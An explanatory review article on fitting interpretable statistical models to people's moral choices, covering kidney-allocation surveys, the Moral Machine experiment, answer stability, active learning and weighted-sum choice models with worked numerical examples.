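# Learning and applying human moral judgements with interpretable machine learning models

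## What it means to learn moral judgements from people's choices

Researchers can study moral judgement by asking many people to make many choices and fitting a statistical model that predicts their answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes such studies of who should receive a kidney, which food bank should get a donation, whom a self-driving car should spare and how a language model should reply to a prompt. Some of these models are *interpretable*, meaning that a person can read and check how they work. Such a model may show which considerations people share, and a hospital or another institution may then use it to guide later decisions.

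Suppose two patients need a kidney and a hospital has only one. One patient is 30 years old and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. The other is 70 and had one drink a month. Neither has any other major health problem. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues put this choice to 289 people recruited online. The patients in the survey varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). These attributes give eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs, and each participant judged every pair.

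Participants chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer in 6.4%. To turn the 8,092 answers into scores, Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model. If two patients have scores p₁ and p₂, the model predicts that a participant will pick the first with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Only the ratios between scores matter, so the most popular patient's score can be set at 1. On that scale, the 30-year-old heavy drinker scored 0.103 and the 70-year-old light drinker 0.070. The predicted chance that a participant gives the kidney to the younger of these two is therefore 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%.

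### The steps of the method

Researchers first choose the *features*, the recorded attributes of an option, such as a patient's age or number of dependents. Freedman and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally should and should not consider, and kept the three categories most often named as acceptable.

People then make *pairwise comparisons*, in which they see two options and say which should be chosen. One could instead ask them directly how much each feature should count, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) observe in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that people seem better at naming relevant features than at saying how much they should count when they conflict.

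The researchers then fit a model to the answers. Many models give each feature a *weight*, a number for how strongly, and in which direction, the feature moves the choice. To test the model, researchers set some answers aside before fitting and measure the share it predicts correctly, called the *held-out accuracy*. Freedman and colleagues did not report such a test, so their scores summarise the answers they collected but don't show how well the scores would predict new ones.

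When many people have answered, their views must be combined. Freedman and colleagues did this by fitting a single model to all 289 people's answers, while other researchers fit one model per person and combine the models by voting. The last step is to apply the learned judgements. In the kidney study, the scores were used only to break ties between solutions that gave the largest possible number of transplants in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients swap willing but incompatible donors. Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and did not advocate using their weights on real patients.

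Flanigan and Si single out two assumptions behind the procedure. The first is that a person's answers about single cases are enough evidence of how they want a whole rule to behave. Someone who wants a rule to spread harm proportionately across groups cannot express that by choosing within one pair, because the choice that fits their wish depends on what happens in all the other pairs. The second assumption is that people can always answer decisively, even when choosing between their mother and a thousand other people.

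### Where the method came from

The method grew out of machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical decision-making into computers and robots, which took shape as a field in the 2000s. Designers could program general principles into a machine, but then had to decide whose principles to use. They could instead have the machine extract patterns from examples, but this tended to produce systems that nobody could interpret. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues at Duke University (2017) proposed a middle course. They suggested taking features from moral philosophy and psychology, asking people to judge dilemmas described by those features, and training a model on the judgements. In the Moral Machine, a popular experiment from the same years, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Other researchers trained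 models on its data to predict the judgements of individuals and groups. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) gathered such work into a research programme. They want researchers to state moral principles as algorithms, measure people's intuitions about particular cases, and revise one or the other wherever the two conflict, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

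### Prediction, description and prescription

Writers on these models often switch, without saying so, between predicting what people will say, describing the considerations behind their answers, and deciding what ought to be done. A model can predict people's answers well and still do the other two badly.

Held-out accuracy measures only how well a model predicts a person's choices. Suppose a person cares whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, point out that a neural network could learn to reproduce this person's answers while representing the rule as a roughly equivalent but unreadable calculation. The network would predict the answers well but fail to describe how the person decides, since nobody could learn from it that the person was applying a simple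 cut-off. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, also distinguish between a machine that reaches a person's verdict and one that reaches it in the person's way, and argue that earlier studies attended mostly to the verdict.

Going from describing people's moral judgements to prescribing what is right is a longer step. Awad and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe to be right and how they reach those judgements, from normative ethics, which concerns what is actually right. Their example is a German commission set up in 2016 to decide which principles should govern self-driving cars. The commission ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to save, while surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. A model that predicted the public's answers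 perfectly would repeatedly conflict with the commission's rule, and more survey data could not show whether the commission or the public was right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that no survey can establish which features really should influence who gets a kidney, and that they do not aim to build a system that tells people what is truly moral.

The aim also affects how one should build the model. People judge the same dilemma differently when its wording changes or when it comes later in a series. Conitzer and colleagues note that a system meant to mirror human judgement would have to reproduce these effects, but one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them. Designers therefore cannot tell whether such an effect in their model is a defect until they have chosen an aim.

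Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's own proposal falls between prediction and prescription. They describe a transplant surgeon woken at three in the morning, with minutes to choose between patients and no time to read their charts. A model trained on the surgeon's own judgements in hundreds of earlier comparisons could estimate what the surgeon would say if informed, rational and impartial. The surgeon would have some reason to be confident in a decision that matched the estimate, and reason to reconsider one that didn't. The estimate is still a prediction, but of an answer nobody has yet given, so it cannot be tested directly against ordinary held-out answers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest approximating the test by giving participants more information, or fewer features to consider, and measuring how their judgements shift. It is also disputed whether the surgeon would have to follow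 the corrected judgement.

### The missing answer key

Most predictions can eventually be checked against the facts. A biopsy can show whether a model was right about a tumour, and a lender can see whether a borrower repaid a loan. No such check shows which patient should have received a kidney. The data contain people's judgements, so held-out accuracy measures agreement with those judgements, whatever their quality. If the participants shared a prejudice, the model that reproduced it most faithfully would get the best score.

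One explanation for the difference, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg attribute to moral subjectivists, is that a diagnosis can be objectively correct but a moral judgement cannot. The case for readable models does not depend on that view. Even if every moral question has a right answer, there is no agreed list of right answers to check a model against. The model's output also cannot be checked like a proof. Conitzer notes in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* that moral reasoning lacks the broadly accepted mathematical framework that logic, reasoning under uncertainty and strategic decision-making have.

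In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggests more generally that people ask to see inside a model when a score on test data fails to capture everything they care about. For example, a hiring algorithm should select productive people and also be ethical and legal, but designers can typically optimise only for productivity directly. He also cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, so test data of the same kind would have confirmed it. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less of the care that had lowered their risk. A person who could read the model would have had a chance to notice the pattern and object to using it this way.

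Moral data can have similar problems. A survey that never mentions race may still include postal codes, which correlate with race and wealth, and a model could rely partly on that correlation to predict people's answers. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal this, but seeing a weight on postal code would at least give researchers a reason to check.

Beyond the score, the main check on a model is to read it and ask whether its reasons are acceptable. Freedman and colleagues defend their own approach on the grounds that people want to know why an act is wrong as well as that it is wrong. They argue that without the reasons, people can neither justify a controversial decision nor tell when the system is malfunctioning. A patient can dispute a rule that counts past drinking against her, provided she can find out that the rule exists. Auditors can also study a closed system from the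 outside by feeding it different cases and recording who loses. Awad and colleagues imagine such an audit finding that a rule favouring patients in good general health disadvantages the poor. But the audit establishes only that poorer patients lose, and someone still has to decide whether the reason they lose is a good one.

### Readable models and explained models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) insists on distinguishing two ways to understand how a model reaches its output. Researchers can build an *interpretable model*, whose form they restrict so that a person can follow how it works. Or they can build an opaque model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. Lipton draws much the same distinction between transparency and post-hoc interpretability, and Keswani and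 colleagues apply the terms to models of moral judgement.

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they match the opaque model only in part, and one that matched it everywhere would make the opaque model unnecessary. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Even close agreement may mislead, because an explanation can reach the same outputs from different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the system of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the simple model can use race even if COMPAS does not. This is a serious weakness for explanations of a moral model, since people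 read them to find out which considerations the model uses.

Later evidence mostly supports her. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) surveys the most common kind of post-hoc explanation, which ranks input features by importance. It reports repeated findings that these rankings misstate what the model does, or are accurate only for some tasks and models, and cites theoretical work suggesting that faithful rankings may be impossible. Lipton is less critical of post-hoc explanations, which can be useful even when they don't show how a model works. The reasons people give for their own choices are explanations of this kind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest using an interpretable model of someone's choices to compare the features that influenced the person with the features the person says ought to matter.

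Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models predict less accurately, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Kidney surveys also yield structured data, which is some reason to expect readable models to predict well there too. But her evidence comes from fields such as criminal justice and power grid maintenance, and people's moral choices may be less orderly.

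A model with a simple form can also be hard to understand. Lipton distinguishes several meanings of "transparent", including that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time and that each part of it has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with thousands of features fails the first test, and one with obscure features fails the second. A feature's weight also depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton notes that the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Moral surveys have a similar problem. Participants who favour the 30-year-old may be thinking of the years of life that a transplant would add, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose experiments that vary life expectancy independently of age. Until someone runs them, a large weight on age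 won't show whether people care about age itself.

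## How moral choices are collected, and how steady the answers are

A model of moral judgement can learn only from the choices that researchers present to people. The Moral Machine collected a few answers from each of millions of people, who almost never saw the same dilemma twice. A kidney survey by researchers mostly at Duke University instead collected hundreds of answers from each of a few dozen people, and deliberately repeated some questions.

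### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe a website they opened in June 2016. Visitors saw two pictures of the same accident, in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable. Each group had between one and five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that included a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors had to press a button to see a written description of the scene.

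Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six contrasts between the groups: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. A computer also randomised three other factors in every dilemma: which group the car would spare by staying on course, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together, the nine factors allow about 26 million different dilemmas.

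The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. These people found and chose to play a popular online game, so they do not represent any country's population. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of American visitors who also filled in a survey about themselves to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. This barely changed the results, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians. However, the reweighting assumes that visitors judge as other people with the same age, gender, income and education do, which may not be true.

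### From answers to an average effect

To summarise the answers, the researchers computed the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) of each factor. This is the average change in the chance that people choose an option (here, sparing a group) when that factor changes and the others vary at random.

In an invented example, visitors judge 200 dilemmas that set a young group against an old one. In 100 of them, the car spares the young by staying on course, and visitors choose that outcome 80 times. In the other 100, the car must swerve to spare the young, and visitors choose to swerve 70 times. Visitors therefore spare the young in 150 of the 200 dilemmas (75%) and the old in 50 (25%), so the AMCE of youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. They also keep the car on course 80 times in the first set and 30 times in the second, which is 55% of all the dilemmas, and swerve in the other 45%, so the AMCE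 of inaction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

The real figures were 0.49 for youth and 0.06 for inaction. Because visitors had to spare one group or the other, an AMCE of 0.49 means that they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time, not that 49% of visitors favoured the young.

The method can separate the two effects because the group in the car's path was chosen at random. Many classic dilemmas lack this feature. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push a man to his death in front of it. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, a 2026 paper, points out that a refusal cannot show whether someone is following a rule against killing or just prefers to do nothing.

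An AMCE also depends on which pairs the experiment allows. The Moral Machine's age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. If half of them had set young against young or old against old, age could not have affected the choice in that half, and the AMCE of youth would have dropped to about 0.25. Awad and colleagues expect that such a change would halve the AMCEs of five of their nine factors and raise those of inaction, being a pedestrian and crossing legally. The gap between 0.49 and 0.06 is therefore partly a product of the pairing rules, and it would be a mistake for a designer to treat the two numbers as fixed moral weights.

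The calculation also assumes that a dilemma's position in the session does not affect how people answer it. The researchers compared AMCEs across all 13 positions and found only small differences. But AMCEs are averages over all visitors, so they would not change if as many people switched from sparing the young to sparing the old as switched the other way. The Moral Machine could not have detected such switching, because hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice.

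### The kidney survey and its features

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, designed their survey to detect it. Participants saw two fictional patients side by side and chose which of them should receive the only available kidney. The researchers ran two studies, with these features:

| Study | Patient feature | Values |
|---|---|---|
| One | Decades of life gained from the transplant | 0, 1, 2 |
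| One | Child dependents | 0, 1, 2 |
| One | Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0, 2, 4 |
| One | Serious crimes committed | 0, 1, 2 |
| Two | Years of life gained from the transplant | 0, 5, 10, 20, 25 |
| Two | Elderly dependents | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Two | Years on the waiting list | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Two | Weekly hours of work possible afterwards | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Two | Weight | six levels, from underweight to very morbidly obese |

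The model cannot give weight to a consideration that the designer leaves out, however much people care about it. Participants who think heavy drinkers should wait longer could express that view in Study One but not in Study Two. Neither study lists the patient's age, which Freedman and colleagues had used, so participants who favour younger patients for reasons other than the years those patients stand to gain could not show that preference. Some participants may also have taken the hours a patient could work as a sign of general health, in which case the model would attribute to work the importance they placed on health.

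In the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues never varied how certain the deaths were or made any of the characters a relative of the visitor. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025) describes a similar forced choice about cars in which the outcomes differ in physical harm, legality and moral responsibility. Only a survey that varies moral responsibility can show how much people care about who was responsible for the danger.

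Designers also limit the possible answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine's forced choices produced the apparent preference for cars that value some lives above others, and they report several studies with a revised design as evidence against that preference. A visitor who thought that age should not matter could show it only indirectly, by following some other rule, such as always keeping the car on course, so that young and old fared equally over many dilemmas. Visitors who had no other rule still had to choose one group to kill.

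### How often people change their answers

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people online for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and asked each to complete ten sessions of 60 scenarios over two weeks. Six scenarios appeared in every session, once each in Study One and twice each in Study Two. The researchers varied the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared to make repeats harder to recognise. Two other scenarios were attention checks, in which the transplant would shorten a patient's life, and the rest were random. Many recruits dropped out, and the analysis covers only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two. They may well have been more careful than those who left.

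*Response stability* is how often a person gives the same answer when the same question is repeated. Boerstler and colleagues measured it as the share of repetitions in which participants gave their more common answer. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The measure cannot fall below 50%, and a person who answered ten repetitions by tossing a coin would score about 62% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

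Three of the six repeated scenarios were meant to be easy. In one of them, both patients would gain 10 years and neither had dependents, but the first had waited seven years and the second only one. The first could also work longer hours and had a healthier weight. Participants were about 99% stable on such cases. The other three scenarios were meant to divide people. In one, the first patient was underweight, would gain 10 years, had waited five and had one elderly dependent. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no dependents and could work twice as many hours. Participants chose the underweight patient 52.9% of the time and were 86.4% stable.

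Boerstler and colleagues put the overall rate of changed answers in controversial cases at around 10–18%. The rate was 10.3% in the one Study One case that really split participants, and between 12.1% and 14.2% for individual cases in Study Two. People differed widely, with individual stability on the controversial cases ranging from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 participants in Study Two never changed an answer to any repeated scenario. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar rates for quite different dilemmas, in which 8–20% of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

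Carelessness does not seem to explain why participants changed their answers. Leaving out the quickest answers barely changed average stability. In the controversial cases, participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the pair just described, the unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and the usual ones 9.1. The number of features to compare also mattered little. The options in one easy scenario differed on all five features, as they did in the hard ones, but participants were 99% stable on it.

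The evidence fits better with the idea that people change their answers when a choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues inferred difficulty from each person's answers rather than asking how hard each choice felt. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, used the weights to score both patients, and treated a small difference between the scores as a sign of difficulty. In the controversial cases, people's answers were more stable when the difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. The method may produce part of this correlation, because the answers used to fit the weights included the repeated ones, and repeatedly switching between two patients pulls their scores together. Still, the result agrees with the response times, which were measured separately.

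A person who changes their answer on close calls may be indifferent between the two patients and pick either one, in which case their way of deciding is steady. Boerstler and colleagues accept this possibility but add that the patients do care who is chosen, so a system that advises on transplants should at least register when the person it copies has no preference.

### Whether the whole model changes

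Six scenarios give little evidence of a person's judgement as a whole, so Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They used both logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. Random forests fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 80.9% of pairs in Study One and 79.6% in Study Two.

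Part of that disagreement arises because sixty answers are few, and two models may differ when each learns from a different small sample. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated participants who always applied one fixed list of rules. Models of these participants agreed on only 88.3% of pairs in Study One and 88.6% in Study Two. The small samples therefore account for roughly eleven or twelve percentage points of disagreement, and real people's inconsistency accounts for the remaining seven to nine. This split is rough because the invented rules may be easier or harder to learn than whatever real people do.

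Models of different people agreed on 75.2% and 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same person on different days. Boerstler and colleagues call this surprising if one expects people to agree with themselves much more than with others. But the true gap is probably wider, because the models of different people contained less random error. The researchers fitted them to all of each person's sessions, which gave up to ten times as many answers as the single sessions used for the models of the same person.

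### The limit on accuracy

Unstable answers limit held-out accuracy. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right 86% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing what made the person waver. The limit for a whole test depends on the mix of questions. If people gave their usual answer 86% of the time on half the questions and 99% of the time on the other half, a model that always predicted the usual answer would score about 92.5%. The real limit would be slightly lower, because luck inflates measured stability, as it does for the coin-tosser who scores 62%.

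Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how stable participants' answers are. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, random forests averaged 91% accuracy in Study One and 89% in Study Two, and accuracy for individual participants ranged from 72% to 97%. A score of 72% might mean that the model missed how the person decides, or that the person decides differently from day to day. Researchers cannot tell which if they ask each question only once, and Boerstler and colleagues report that studies of this kind almost always ask only once.

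The remedy is to repeat questions. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time and their answers are independent, the majority of three answers will match the usual one about 95% of the time. But asking everything three times triples the length of the survey. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be enough where the choices are clear or where 80–90% stability is acceptable, as it might be for choosing a snack. For decisions about who gets a kidney, they recommend asking the same people the same questions at different times. They also note that people are least reliable on close calls, which reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two patients.

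### Choosing the next question

Some researchers try to shorten surveys by *active learning*, in which a program uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question. Suppose a participant has always favoured the patient who would gain more years. Another choice between 25 years and five, with everything else equal, would reveal almost nothing new. A choice between five extra years and two extra dependents would help show how the participant weighs years against dependents. One method picks the pair of patients whose scores under the current model are closest. A Bayesian method tracks the many models that still fit the answers and picks the pair for which their predictions differ most.

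Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested both methods against randomly chosen questions. They simulated the participants, so they knew each one's true weights and could change them. As long as the weights stayed fixed, both methods learned faster than random questioning.

They then had each simulated participant change preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some participants dropped all features but one, some began with one and added the rest, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered and overtook random questioning again, within 10 to 20 questions in favourable cases. With ten features and a late change, both methods often did no better than random questions over the rest of the 50-question survey, and sometimes did worse. Before the change,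 the program had chosen questions to refine weights that the participant no longer held afterwards. Random questions are less efficient, but they do not depend on earlier answers.

A similar problem arises when the model class is wrong, meaning that no model in it can express how the person decides. Keswani and colleagues simulated participants who used short chains of if–then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50 regardless of exact age, while the program assumed a weighted sum. With few features, active learning did about as well as random questioning or worse, and with many features it did only slightly better. This happened because the program chose questions suited to finding the best weighted sum, which the participants were not using. Leaving out features that participants relied on also shrank active learning's advantage over random questioning.

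When random variation affected only the final choice, and so mattered most in close calls, the Bayesian method outperformed random questions even at high levels of variation. When the weights varied from one question to the next, that advantage disappeared at almost every level tested. The kidney survey shows signs of both patterns, since participants were least consistent on close calls and their fitted models also differed between sessions. It is therefore unclear from the survey whether active learning would help with real people, and Keswani and colleagues recommend caution rather than abandoning the method.

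Even when active learning works, the data depend on the model used to choose the questions. If the questions were chosen on the assumption that people use weighted sums, that assumption will have shaped the data available to a researcher who later wants to test whether people use if–then rules instead. Random questions are safer for comparing different kinds of model.

### Judgements that change with experience

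People can also change their judgements because they have learned something. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) describes an experiment in which 130 participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as human figures inside the spots of a die. Both dice held the same number of people, but the people were spread over different numbers of spots. Some participants were told "correct" when they saved the group with fewer spots, others when they saved the group with more. After 30 rounds they had learned these arbitrary rules well, and they kept to them for 20 more rounds without feedback.

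In a second experiment, with 240 people, the groups in the last 20 rounds were unequal in size. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports a large shift away from the taught rule and towards saving more lives when the rule favoured saving the smaller group. Participants may have treated the spots as a puzzle with a right answer rather than a moral principle, particularly when the same number of people would die either way. The results suggest that feedback can steer answers where people have no strong view, but has much less effect on a consideration they already care about.

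Surveys often give milder feedback. After 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine visitors saw a summary of their choices next to the average visitor's, and some then played again. To check whether this affected the results, Awad and colleagues analysed only each visitor's first complete session. The average marginal component effects (AMCEs) were similar in size and had the same direction as in the full data.

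People can also learn from the outcomes of their moral choices. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 people across four experiments a series of 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before making the next, and they shifted towards whichever approach had been producing better results. Unlike doctors, participants in a kidney survey never see what happens to patients, so a model fitted to their answers may describe judgements that experience would have changed.

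### Hypothetical and real choices

Survey participants' choices don't affect real patients, so people might choose differently if the decision were real. The evidence on this is thin, and *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, reports conflicting results and a gap between what people judge right and what they do. In the footbridge dilemma, most people judged by the rule against killing but acted according to the number of lives saved. However, they were acting in a simulation and knew that no one would be hurt. The review treats virtual reality as only a small step from judgement towards real behaviour.

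*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, also from 2025, criticises how researchers score such comparisons. They habitually count acting as "utilitarian" and refraining as "deontological", meaning rule-based, which assumes a disputed theory of moral thinking. If someone refuses to push in a questionnaire but pushes in a simulation, their behaviour differs, but researchers cannot conclude from these labels that the person's principles have changed.

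None of this work compares answers in a kidney survey with decisions about real transplants. Boerstler and colleagues warn that doctors or patients, who have something at stake, might give more or less stable answers than their online volunteers, and for different reasons. Awad and colleagues expect that opinions about self-driving cars may shift once the cars have killed real, identifiable people.

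Whether such a gap would discredit a survey depends on what its model is for. A model meant to predict what surgeons will do needs data on their behaviour. But Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney, not whom they would give it to. If the model is meant to remind a tired surgeon of their own considered view, a choice made at three in the morning is not obviously better evidence of that view than an answer given calmly in advance.

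## Models that add up weighted considerations

Researchers usually turn a list of choices into a readable model by assuming that people add up considerations. In a kidney survey, a patient might gain points for each dependent and lose points for each daily drink, and participants would tend to choose the patient with the higher total. Anyone can check such a model by hand. But people may not decide this way, and the fitted weights can look sensible even when people don't.

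### From weights to a probability

An option's *utility* is the total score that a model gives it. To calculate it, one multiplies the value x of each feature by its weight w and adds the results:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

If people always chose the option with the higher utility, this formula would be enough. But they sometimes change their answers, mostly on close calls, so a second formula turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

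P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

Here exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Two options with equal utilities each have a 50% chance. If one option's utility is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%.

In an invented example, two patients need the same kidney:

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
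| Decades of life gained | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Dependents | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Daily drinks | −0.2 | 4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Utility | | | | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Patient A trails by 1.1, and exp(1.1) is about 3, so the chance that a participant chooses A is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. This could mean that each participant would pick A a quarter of the time if asked repeatedly, or that a quarter of participants would always pick A. Researchers can't use the model to tell which is true if they pool answers from people who each answered only once.

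The weights also work as exchange rates. Since 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, an extra decade of life counts as much as 1.5 dependents, and one dependent makes up for three daily drinks. A hospital's ethics committee could look at these rates and object to them.

The ratios are easier to interpret than the weights themselves. Doubling every weight in the example would leave the exchange rates the same but lower A's chance from 25% to 10%. Large weights can mean that a person answers very consistently, so a larger weight on dependents doesn't necessarily show that one person cares more about dependents than another does.

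A weight also differs from an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which measures a change in probability. Giving Patient A one dependent would always add 0.6 to A's utility. In the example, this would raise A's chance of being chosen from 25% to 38%. If A's utility had been 3 higher than the other patient's, the same dependent would raise that chance only from 95% to 97%.

Economists derive the probability formula from random utility theory, which Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*. The theory divides an option's utility into the weighted sum and a random part, which covers whatever the researcher cannot explain. In this theory, people choose the option with the higher total. If the random parts are independent and follow a type I extreme value distribution, the formula above follows exactly. The "random"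 part can include a passing mood or a misread question, but also a moral consideration that the researcher forgot to record.

### Finding the weights

Researchers usually estimate the weights by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the collected answers most probable. Any set of weights gives a probability for each answer, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of all the answers.

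Suppose a participant judges ten pairs in which the patients differ only in that one has an extra dependent, and chooses that patient eight times. A weight of 0.6 gives each such choice a probability of about 0.646, so the likelihood is 0.646⁸ × 0.354², or about 0.0038. A weight of 1.39 gives a probability of 0.8 and a likelihood of about 0.0067. No other weight gives a higher likelihood, because the participant chose that patient in 0.8 of the pairs. With several features, a computer adjusts all the weights together until the likelihood stops rising.

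If the participant had chosen the patient with the extra dependent all ten times, a larger weight would always have fitted better, and the estimate would have grown without limit. Researchers usually prevent this by penalising very large weights. But a huge weight may mean only that the survey never included a case where the other patient had a large enough advantage to outweigh the extra dependent.

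### One formula with several names

The Bradley–Terry model that Freedman and colleagues fitted to their kidney survey uses the same formula in a different notation. If each patient's score p equals exp(U), then p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) becomes the formula above. They gave each patient a separate score, but a model that calculates scores from patients' features can also score patients nobody has judged.

Statisticians would call the feature-based version a logistic regression on the differences between the two patients' features. Economists call it a conditional logit, the name used in McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). They also use it for choices among more than two options. The probability of choosing an option is then its exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all the options.

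Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, criticise this extension for assuming the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that adding a third option never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing the first two. Suppose participants are evenly split between a young patient with no dependents and an older one with two. If we add a second older patient who matches the first on every feature, the conditional logit gives each of the three a one-third chance. But people who favoured the young patient have no obvious reason to change their minds, so the young patient's chance should stay near a half. Wise and Hausman proposed a model that allows the random parts of similar options to be correlated. The problem does not arise within a survey of pairs, but it could if researchers used the weights to predict choices from a longer waiting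 list.

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that analysts can use, or misuse, a logit model without any theory of how people choose. The formula may fit well only because it is a convenient curve, so a good fit does not show that participants add up weighted considerations.

### Learning one person's weights from eight answers

A Moral Machine session had only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate many weights for one visitor. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, who included some of the experiment's creators, made an early attempt to get round this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). They first reduced the number of weights. Each outcome was described by 24 counts, covering the 20 characters as well as circumstances such as crossing on a red light. A table of zeros and ones then converted these counts into 18 more abstract features, such as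 "old", "female" and "doctor". Two old men and an old woman, for example, would count as three for "old". When a visitor saved a female doctor rather than an ordinary man, the choice could help the model estimate the weights on both "female" and "doctor".

Eighteen weights are still too many to estimate from a dozen answers alone, so Kim and colleagues used a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. It treats each person's weights as drawn from a distribution for that person's group, such as a country. The model simultaneously estimates the group's average weights, how much the weights vary among its members, and each member's own weights. When a person's answers provide little information, the estimate stays close to the group's average.

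In a simplified, invented example, the group's average weight on youth is 1.0 and its members typically differ from that by 0.3. One visitor's eight answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 2.0, with a standard error of 0.6. The model averages the two figures, counting each in proportion to one over its squared uncertainty. The group's figure counts for 1 / 0.3², about 11.1, and the visitor's for 1 / 0.6², about 2.8, so the estimate is 1.2. With 72 similar answers instead of eight, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 and the estimate would rise to about 1.7. Someone with an unusual view will therefore look more conventional than they are until they have answered many questions.

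The model also learns which weights tend to be correlated. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that highly values infants to also highly value pregnant women, so an answer about one group would also shift the model's estimate for the other.

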